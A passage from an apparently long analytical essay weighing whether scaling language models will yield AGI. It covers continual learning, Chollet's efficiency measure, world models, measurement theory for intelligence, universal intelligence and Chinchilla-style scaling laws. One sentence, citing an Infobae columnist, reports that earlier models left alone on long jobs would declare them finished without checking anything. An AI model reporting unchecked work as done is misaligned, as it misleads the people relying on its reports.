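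Marcus is right that some people tell the simple story. Dario Amodei, recalling his 2017 hypothesis, said in February 2026 that ingenuity and new methods matter little compared with computation, data and length of training. So the harness counts against the strict version of the scaling view, but the looser version always allowed for a harness.

### Learning after training

A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so it carries over from one session to the next only what the software around it saves. Training a larger model on more text lets it learn more during training, but its parameters still contain no information about what happens afterward.

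An obvious remedy is to go on training the model while people use it. Skalse (2023), in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, describes the obstacle, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes the parameters $\theta$ according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new material and $\eta$ is a small step size. The loss on the old material appears nowhere in this formula. A step that improves the model's grasp of a client's accounts may therefore damage its French, if both depend on some of the same parameters. Developers can mix old material in with the new, or limit how far the parameters move. Skalse accepts that such methods allow some lifelong learning, but thought that reaching anything like the human level would take an idea nobody had yet had. One reader objected that people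 forget things all the time as well, and another that OpenAI could extract the useful parts of users' conversations and train on them.

People on the scaling side often reply that the parameters don't need to change. A model can learn from what is in its prompt, developers keep making prompts longer, and a harness can save notes and look them up. But an office worker who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would get through 5 million words in 250 working days. That is about 6.5 million tokens, more than six times what fits in a million-token prompt, so the harness or the model must select what to keep. Further training could improve that skill, and the developer can train the next model on some of the rest a few months later. However, notes work better for facts than for know-how, such as how to negotiate well.

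The workarounds have already achieved a good deal. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, writes that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a row would get lost, forgetting the middle of a long job or reporting it finished without checking anything. He and his colleagues corrected faults like these with rules outside the model. But Hassabis still listed memory and continual learning as unsolved in April 2026.

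### Learning from few examples

Skalse gives a small example of why more data of the same kind may not help. A simple network, in which every input connects to every output, is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only odd ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the network can get a perfect score by always writing 1 in the last place. When given 0110, it answers 0111, whereas a child who had copied three or four numbers would have understood the task. A billion more odd numbers would not correct the network, because the wrong rule makes no errors on them.

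Large language models have a more flexible design and learn from far more varied data. GPT-3 could already pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. But Sutskever complains that a similar failure to generalise still happens on a larger scale, when developers train a model heavily on the kinds of problem that appear in tests and it then makes silly mistakes on slightly different ones.

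François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data, or by building in the right rules. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks of

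$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from what the system has practised. Priors are what its designers built in, and experience is what it has practised since.

Suppose that systems A and B both score 80% on the same set of puzzles, and that neither had any relevant rules built in, but A practised on a million puzzles of that kind and B on a hundred. They have equal skill at these puzzles. Assume that each system's score starts at zero after one puzzle and rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in practice. A needed six tenfold increases to reach 80%, so it gains about 13 points from each, while B needed two, so it gains 40. If both then practise on a hundred puzzles of a new kind and learn at the same rates as before, A will score about 27% and B 80%.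 The original test could not show this difference because it recorded only the final scores.

Sutskever used a similar comparison in his 2025 interview. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another for 100, and both do very well. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks today's models resemble the first.

This matters when extrapolating test scores, because developers have increased the amount of practice along with everything else, and higher scores may reflect only that. The priors in Chollet's formula can also mislead. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a purely symbolic program that solves about 13% of the public puzzles in the second edition of Chollet's ARC-AGI test for a few thousandths of a cent each. But they guided the program with pattern-matchers based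 on "core knowledge", so some of its efficiency comes from what its designers supplied.

There are good replies to Chollet. Evolution gives people a great deal to start with, and a model's first stage of training can be seen as a very expensive substitute for that. On this view the fair comparison is between a newborn and a trained model, and the trained model learns quite a lot from a short prompt. A developer also has to train System A only once and can then make a million copies with the same skill, while every human accountant has to start from the beginning. If most paid work consists of tasks for which someone can collect enough practice material, a system could pass the test in OpenAI's charter and still be unintelligent by Chollet's measure. It would struggle with work that changes quickly or that has left few records.

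In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that scale gives models wide coverage but that people still do most of the adapting, for example by choosing the prompts and the settings for further training. He adds that a language model faced with a problem that suits a decision tree cannot turn into a decision tree. This second point is weak because a person can't turn into one either, and both people and language models can write down a decision tree and follow it.

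### Models of the physical world

A world model, in LeCun's sense, is an internal simulation that lets a system predict what would happen if it took an action, such as pulling the bottom book out of a stack. He argues that text cannot supply one because it covers only a narrow and abstract part of what people know. A reader of Skalse's post illustrated this with the challenge of describing a face precisely enough for a painter who has never seen it to paint it. Skalse answered that one could in principle dictate the picture as a grid of coloured squares, but people rarely write such things down.

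LeCun supports the argument with arithmetic. A typical large model trains on some 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

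through the eyes alone.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as in the second before, while text is knowledge that people have already condensed. Children born blind receive hardly any of those 115 terabytes and still grow up generally intelligent. LeCun could answer that they learn about the physical world through touch and movement, which a text-only model lacks. That is a better argument, but it no longer depends on the amount of data.

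Developers also now train leading models on images as well as text, and some on sound and video, and they can let a model practise in simulated environments. LeCun's remaining objection is that predicting every detail of a video, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is wasteful. He wants networks to predict an abstract description of the next scene that leaves such details out. Whether his method scales better is an open empirical question, and his failed "GPT-5000" forecast is a reason for some caution.

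How much this gap matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system can reach the "Competent" level defined by Morris and colleagues without doing physical work, so it would need a world model only to the extent that desk work requires one, as engineering and architecture do.

### Forming new concepts

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" for whether a system can produce new ideas. Reports give two versions. In The Free Press Journal's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the cutoff is 1901 and the system would have to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

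Text prediction might fail to produce theories that contradict the training text. Physicists in 1901 generally wrote about light as a wave in the ether, a substance they thought filled all space. A network trained on their writing lowers its loss by predicting that the next sentence about light will agree with them. It would assign a low probability to Einstein's 1905 statement that the ether was superfluous. A larger network would imitate the physicists of 1901 more accurately. IT之家 mentions a paper in which Tom Zahavy of DeepMind makes a related claim, that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. He thinks AI systems will need to run simulations in virtual environments to gain some physical intuition before they start on the formulas.

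The best reply comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results rather than for agreeing with anyone. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go in 2016, move 37 of one game astonished experts because hardly any human would have considered it. The program chose the move using search and what it had learned from games against itself. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and a developer who wanted to reward new theories of physics in the same way would need a program that could tell good theories from bad ones, at least by checking them against known experiments. Software can check formal proofs in mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for most new concepts in law, history or business.

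The test has drawbacks. Far less text survives from before 1901 than current models train on, so a failure might mean only that the model had too little training data. A single later document accidentally left in the training set could also reveal the answer. Almost no physicist alive in 1901 would have passed, so a system could match most professionals without passing.

### How two older sets of objections have fared

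Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI scaling myths* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Their central argument is that step 3 does not follow from step 2, because no law like the one for loss predicts which new abilities will appear. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, adding data will eventually stop helping, because the existing data will already include all the tasks.

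They also warn that a trend line doesn't show when it is about to flatten. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s, and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because manufacturers decided that more speed was no longer worth the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor thought something similar might be happening to the size of language models. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4 and was at least as good, and the biggest models at Anthropic and Google were also no longer the companies' most capable.

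Part of this has held up well. If the AI Futures Project's guess about GPT-4.5 is right, the largest training runs stopped growing for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor also identified code as a field where a system might improve by generating its own training data, as AlphaGo's successors did. Later models have made some of their largest gains in code and mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor expected such fields to be exceptions, and it is still unclear how well the method works on tasks where no program can check the results.

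Other parts of their argument have held up poorly. They noted that language models did poorly on tests of learning to solve unseen tasks, but the leading models have since become far better at these. They thought ability no longer limited the use of AI, yet companies still compete for the most demanding work. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called Anthropic's newest model a "bazooka for your hardest and most complex tasks". They also saw a warning sign in company heads playing down AGI, but Hassabis, for one, has since moved his forecast closer while keeping a demanding definition. Their main prediction, like nostalgebraist's, remains untested for scaling alone.

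Skalse's post collects arguments that he did not necessarily accept, and he gave a fair amount of weight to both short and long timelines. Several of the arguments are against the idea that good enough text prediction must bring general intelligence. He says that even GPT-1 was more accurate than people at guessing the next word. Gwern puts people at 0.7 bits per character, well below what GPT-3 achieved, but this is a different measure, so the two claims need not conflict. If Skalse is right, matching people at prediction is not enough, and the scaling argument depends on reaching some still lower loss whose value nobody knows.

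He then imagines a program that stores all its training text in a table and looks up what usually came next. With enough text and storage, its predictions would also become as accurate as anyone wanted, but nobody would expect it to lead to AGI in practice. So the scaling side still has to show that loss falls fast enough to reach the necessary level with obtainable amounts of data and computation, not just that it keeps falling.

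Skalse also cites an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Fodor concluded that thoughts have parts that combine by rules, like the words of a sentence. Neural networks do not obviously store information this way, so they might hit a limit. One commenter replied that digital computers also produce exact symbols from continuous electric currents, and another asked what brains have that networks lack. Skalse answered that a network can represent such structures but might not learn them in a way that generalises. Later progress in mathematics and programming, which rely heavily on rules and variables, makes such a hard limit less likely.

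Skalse's concrete examples have held up worst. GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not solve a small maze described in words or reverse a long word, and he took this as evidence that it relied partly on memorised games. Commenters argued over whether ChatGPT could multiply two four-digit numbers, and one reported that its answer to 1,024 times 2,047 was far off. Models that write out intermediate steps or run a short program now handle such problems easily. His point about forgetting has held up much better, since Hassabis and Sutskever were still working on versions of the same problem in 2026.

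### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Critics of the scaling view often quote this figure, which does show that most of these researchers did not accept the claim in its strict form. However, the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample of the field, and they answered before most of the progress described above. The question also didn't define what counts as a current approach, so someone who thought of long reasoning and reinforcement learning as new methods could have answered "unlikely" and seen later progress as confirming their answer.

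The question also wasn't about when AGI would arrive. Hassabis expects it within three years and suspects it will take another breakthrough or two, so he could have given the same answer as Marcus.

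## The view that intelligence is not a quantity that can be extrapolated

Advocates of scaling and most of their critics disagree about how to make AI systems more intelligent, but some critics doubt that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Extending a trend line requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts, and these critics say nobody has shown that intelligence has one. If they are right, this casts doubt on step 4 of the argument from scaling, which treats gains on many tests as growth in one ability, and on step 6, which claims that this ability keeps growing past human level.

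Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, criticizes Sam Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner for assuming that intelligence is a quantity. Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" is meaningful only if intelligence comes in equal units. Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren works as a measurement only if the stages of school lie at definite distances along one line. Brock suggests these stages may simply be changes that human children go through in a certain order. His title is stronger than his argument, which is that nobody has justified treating intelligence as a quantity.

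### What makes an attribute a quantity

Brock takes his standard from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances are additive as well as ordered. Length meets both conditions. A five-metre rod is longer than a three-metre rod, and the difference between them is itself a length, two metres. In symbols, whenever $a > b$ there is some $c$ of the same kind such that $a = b + c$. This is why it makes sense to ask how many metres long something is. Nationality fails both conditions because nationalities have no order.

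Some scales only rank things. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. Brock points out that corundum, at 9, is about twice as hard as topaz, at 8, but diamond, at 10, is about four times as hard as corundum. We know that these one-point steps are unequal only because there are other ways to measure hardness, and nobody has another measure like that for intelligence. An IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70.

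According to Michell, anyone who wants to measure something new has to find out by experiment whether it is additive before building an instrument. He thinks psychologists skipped this experiment from the start. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychological measurement in 1860, treated the smallest noticeable difference in sensation as a unit and counted units, taking it for granted that they add up.

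Michell describes a test of whether differences in an attribute such as loudness are additive. Suppose a listener judges that tones A and B differ in loudness by as much as tones D and E, and that B and C differ by as much as E and F. If the differences are additive, the listener should also judge that A and C differ by as much as D and F. A real listener might not, in which case loudness would fail the test. A similar test for AI models would need a way to tell, without relying on the disputed scores, whether GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2.

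Psychologists mostly use a looser definition of measurement. In one university library, Michell found 44 books that defined the term, and 39 of them defined it as assigning numbers, or something similar, to things according to a rule. By that standard, any numerical ranking of AI models would count as measuring intelligence. Brock quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test".

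None of this shows that intelligence isn't a quantity, though the burden of proof is still on anyone who extrapolates it. Michell accepts that temperature and density are quantities even though all the evidence is indirect, since temperatures can't be laid end to end as lengths can. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, point out that things were hot and cold long before anyone had a thermometer. Some specialists in mental testing reply to Michell that they do check their statistical models against data, but such a check tests several assumptions together and can't isolate the assumption that intelligence is a quantity.

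### Three forecasts from the same four models

Suppose four successive models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a test of intelligence, and a human expert scores 80. If only the order of the scores means anything, any other numbers in the same order describe the models equally well. For example, we could replace each score $s$ with $2^{s/10}$ or with $100(1-2^{-s/10})$.

| | Original score | First relabelling | Second relabelling |
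|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 4 | 75 |
| Model 3 | 30 | 8 | 87.5 |
| Model 4 | 40 | 16 | 93.75 |
| Human expert | 80 | 256 | 99.6 |
| First model to match the expert if the latest gain repeats each time | Model 8 | Model 34 | Model 5 |

The original scores show steady progress, the first relabelling shows an explosion, and the second shows a plateau, although the models are the same. The last row forecasts when a model will match the expert, assuming that each later model gains as many points as model 4 did. The scale that looks explosive gives the latest date because it stretches the gap between model 4 and the expert far more than it stretches model 4's gain.

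The forecasts disagree because the forecaster drew a straight line on each scale. Someone who instead continued each column's pattern, doubling the score in one and halving the distance to 100 in the other, would get model 8 both times. So relabelling doesn't make all forecasting arbitrary, but it does remove any reason to trust a straight line on one scale over a straight line on another, and words like "steady" and "accelerating" mean nothing until someone justifies a scale.

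How freely we can relabel an attribute's values depends on the attribute. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) defines types of scale by the symmetries of the attribute, which determine how much the numbers can change while still describing it correctly. With length, we can change only the unit, for example from metres to feet. With everyday temperature scales, we can also move the zero, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a straight line on a graph stays straight. With only a ranking, a straight line can become any rising curve.

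Altman's formula for intelligence $I$ and resources $R$, $I \approx a\log_{10}R + b$, has this problem. Define a new score $J = 10^{(I-b)/a}$, which keeps every model in the same order. The formula becomes

$$J \approx R,$$

so the strongly diminishing returns have disappeared. Without a reason to prefer $I$ to $J$, the formula says only that more resources make a more intelligent model.

Altman also says that the economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. That claim, too, depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. But his two statements together imply that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies the value by more than the previous one did, and economists could check this in dollars without measuring intelligence.

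Aschenbrenner's inference from equal jumps in effective compute to equal jumps in ability is harder to defend. Compute can be measured in factors of ten, but there is no agreed sense in which two jumps in ability are equal. He can still forecast that models will do an AI researcher's job by a certain date, but he needs evidence about that job, which the size of the earlier jump doesn't provide.

### Progress that leads somewhere else

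Forecasters can go wrong even when they extrapolate a genuine quantity. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is thinking that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Admirers hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its Watson system in similar terms, and GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence".

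The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the belief that all work on computer intelligence since the earliest programs lies on one continuous path to AI. This belief makes even a trivial advance look like a step closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

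Height is a quantity by Michell's test. If the monkey climbs two metres a minute, a forecaster could plot its progress as a straight line in real units, extend the line to the moon and predict an arrival in about 365 years. The forecast fails because the tree ends. The first-step objection therefore doesn't depend on Michell's. An ideal scale of intelligence would answer Michell's objection, but it wouldn't show that today's methods can reach the top of the scale.

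Whether a line of work is like climbing the tree depends on what limits the method. Deep Blue's limit was obvious, since no amount of extra computation would have enabled it to translate a letter. GPT-3 is a harder case for Mitchell, because its successors still start out as text predictors and have become good at a wide range of things that GPT-3 did badly. Calling it a step toward general intelligence therefore looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021. Mitchell noted at the time that researchers disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough for humanlike understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. They still disagree, and past progress can't settle the question, because a method that will eventually fall short can have just as good a record until it reaches its limit.

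Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, goes further and argues that no continuation of scaling can produce AGI by itself. Bakshi, a lawyer, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none reduces to another. That would suggest that progress on one doesn't bring progress on the rest, but two things can be irreducible to each other and still have a common cause. For example, the weight and price of a cargo of coal belong to different sciences, yet loading more coal raises both. Experiments would have to show whether training on more text helps models meet several of the 23 constraints at once, and Bakshi, to his credit, makes five predictions that could turn out false.

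### Predictions that could fail

If any improvement counts as progress, no result can count against the theory. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin examine whether the scaling hypothesis has this weakness. They divide the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version, but not in the same way as Gwern.

In their weak version of the hypothesis, the loss on text the model hasn't seen falls as a power law, $L = aC^{k}$, where $C$ is the computation used for training and $k$ is negative. They cite early measurements in which $k$ ranged from −0.07 to −0.35 depending on the task. At those values, ten times the computation would lower the loss by 15% to 55%. This version is falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling in larger runs. But they find it uninteresting, because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with what models can do.

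The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls, but it doesn't specify which abilities or at what loss. Supporters can therefore count any surprising ability in the next model as a success or, if none appears, say that it needs a larger model. Psychologists also describe some human abilities as emergent, but they can check their explanations against abilities that people are known to have.

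This is a fair criticism of anyone who says only that scaling will bring new abilities, though Gwern did admit that he didn't know which ones. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make unpredictability part of the scaling hypothesis, and a supporter of scaling can leave it out. Aschenbrenner named a job and a year, so events can prove him wrong, even if people argue about what counts as doing the job. His forecast could fail without refuting scaling in general, because someone else could name a later year. The general claim therefore becomes testable only when its supporters commit to a deadline or a limit on resources.

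Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest that researchers register their predictions before training, name the abilities they expect, and use several kinds of scoring rule so that the choice of rule cannot create or hide a jump. They also want a theory that explains why a model of a given size should have a given ability. This theory will take longer to develop. It makes sense to test whether apes understand what others are thinking because apes had to cooperate and compete, but there is no comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for.

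### Scales that might have equal steps

A scale can have meaningful steps. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points in a long match, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. The ratings can also fail a test much like Michell's. If A takes 76% against B, and B takes 76% against C, the gaps should add up to 400 points and A should take about 91% against C.

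Chess is only one game, however. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) discuss a proposal to compare AI systems in a similar way across many tasks. They consider it incomplete because someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one matters. They instead include every task a computer could set and derive the weights mathematically.

They picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is a weighted sum of its results in all such environments:

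$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person.
- $\mu$ is one environment, including the rules by which it gives rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
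- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence should be preferred. With these weights, agents that follow the principle do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

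The measure scores narrow systems sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do nothing outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The scale also has equal steps, in the sense that a gain of 0.01 is the same amount of weighted reward at any point on it.

Nobody can calculate the score, because finding $K(\mu)$ requires knowing which short programs eventually produce a description of the environment and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, meaning that calculations can approach the true value but never reach it,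 and that building a practical test is therefore not straightforward.

The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a task may have a short description in one programming language and a long one in another. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and a maze. Agent A's expected reward is 0.8 in the coin game and 0.2 in the maze, and agent B's is 0.5 in the coin game and 1.0 in the maze.

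| Reference machine | Bits needed for the coin game | Bits needed for the maze | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second. So changing the reference machine can change the order of the agents, whereas relabelling the four models left their order unchanged. The disagreement is limited because one machine can run the other's programs through a translator. But if the translator takes 100 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

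The measure is also badly suited to extrapolation. The weights add up to at most 1, as do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1 and any rising trend has to flatten. If the shortest description of a tax adviser's work took 1,000 bits, which is probably far too few, doing the work perfectly would add at most $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, to the score. A system already good at simple environments could therefore learn most human jobs without a noticeable change in its universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

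They have therefore shown that a single scale of intelligence can be defined precisely, and Brock is wrong if he thinks the idea is incoherent. But the steps on their scale are equal by definition, and Michell could still ask for evidence that what they define is what people mean by intelligence. Nor could anyone plot their score against computation to see whether past progress was linear.

### Forecasting tasks instead of intelligence

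A forecaster can also answer the objection by predicting success on specific tasks instead of measuring intelligence. Whether a model can pass a bar exam, repair a given program or run a company's accounts for a month is observable. In the example of the four models, the same model came first in every column, and whether it had matched the expert didn't depend on the column either. Predicting that a model will succeed at a certain task by a certain date requires a reliable rule linking resources to success on that task, but not a scale of intelligence.

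This works well for individual tasks, and Michell accepts that a test may be useful for predicting success in a training course even if nobody knows what it measures. But he says this raises the scientific question of why the test predicts success. The answer matters when conditions change. A typing test might be good at identifying productive clerks until the office starts using dictation software. Similarly, a rule that linked computation to success on past tasks could fail when developers change how they train models, or when the next task differs from the earlier ones.

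Although AGI involves many tasks, some definitions of it don't require a scale of intelligence. To apply the test in OpenAI's charter, one could list all economically valuable work and calculate the share that AI systems do better than people, which is a legitimate quantity. Brock objects that economic value is a relation between a thing and the people who want it, so it can change while the thing stays the same. For example, machine translation can lower a translator's rates without making her less intelligent.

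Brock also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a product nobody would call a mind. Brock is right that neither standard measures intelligence, but someone who wants to know when AI will transform the labour market can still use the charter's definition, as long as they don't treat the result as a measure of intelligence.

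Separate forecasts are difficult to extend to the whole list. Forecasters have long records for only a small part of human work, mostly the part that is easy to test. For the rest, they have to assume that success on the tasks they can measure is evidence about the tasks they can't. This assumption is a different form of step 4. It doesn't require intelligence to be additive, but it does require abilities to rise together. People look for this pattern when they search for a general factor in models' scores or combine many benchmarks into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

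Some claims about superintelligence can't be turned into a list of tasks. The claim that it will be as far above us as we are above mice, for example, compares two distances, which requires the scale that Michell says is missing. The claim that it will design a working fusion reactor is different because it is a forecast about a specific task and could turn out to be true or false.

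## From more computation to lower error: what scaling laws and efficiency gains support

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are about computation and loss, which are much easier to measure than intelligence. A developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, and two laboratories that test the same model on the same text will get the same loss. It is less clear how far the formulas relating computation to loss hold beyond the training runs they were fitted to, and how much of the recent progress they explain.

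### Two formulas for loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with anything from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion, not counting those that merely store the vocabulary. They plotted loss against computation with both axes logarithmic, and the best runs at each budget lay close to a straight line. As a formula, this is

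$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computation used in training and $C_c$ is a constant that sets the height of the curve. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89$, so each tenfold increase removes about 11% of whatever loss is left.

With enough computation, this formula predicts a loss arbitrarily close to zero, which is impossible for ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend could not continue indefinitely. They calculated that at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, their law for computation would predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed, so at least one law had to fail by that size.

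Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a law with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens.
- $E = 1.69$ is the floor, the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text, because the text itself is partly unpredictable.
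- $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$ determine how much loss comes from having too few parameters.
- $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$ determine how much comes from having too little text.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would give $1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$. This hundredfold increase in computation would halve the part of the loss that training can remove but lower the total by only 6%. Another hundredfold increase would bring the loss to about 1.75.

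Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a bigger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and text in equal proportion. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99 for nearly the same computation as Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat it on most tests. A scaling law describes one way of training models, and a better way can have a different law. For two years, developers had followed a law that fit the runs it was based on but led them to build models that were too large for their training text.

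### Where the floor lies

Hoffmann's constants have also changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They got $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. They also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow, because justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs.

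With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, which falls to 1.89 with ten times the parameters and data. The first constants, fitted to largely the same runs, predicted a loss of 1.81 for the larger model. Under the new constants, no model of any size can reach 1.81, because the minimum loss they allow is higher.

It is even harder to tell whether the loss has a floor at all. Suppose a laboratory has three runs, at 1, 10 and 100 units of computation. In one formula, the loss has a floor of 1, and the part above the floor starts at 2 and shrinks by 20% with each tenfold increase in computation. In the other, the loss has no floor, starts at 2.99 and shrinks by 12.7% with each tenfold increase.

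| Computation | Loss with a floor | Loss without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The two formulas never differ by more than 0.01 over the measured runs, which is easy to mistake for noise. A millionfold beyond the last run, they differ by about a third. Gwern's projection for GPT-3's successors, a loss of 1.24 after a thousandfold increase in computation, came from a curve without a floor. (His figures aren't directly comparable with Hoffmann's, since the models predicted different text and split it into tokens differently.)

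A high floor on loss does not necessarily weaken the case for scaling, because it may mean that current models are closer than people thought to predicting text as well as anything could. But it does mean that the slope of past training runs is not evidence that loss will keep falling for a long time.

The slope can also change partway. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but cites *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), for cases where simple ones fail. With one break, their formula is

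$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

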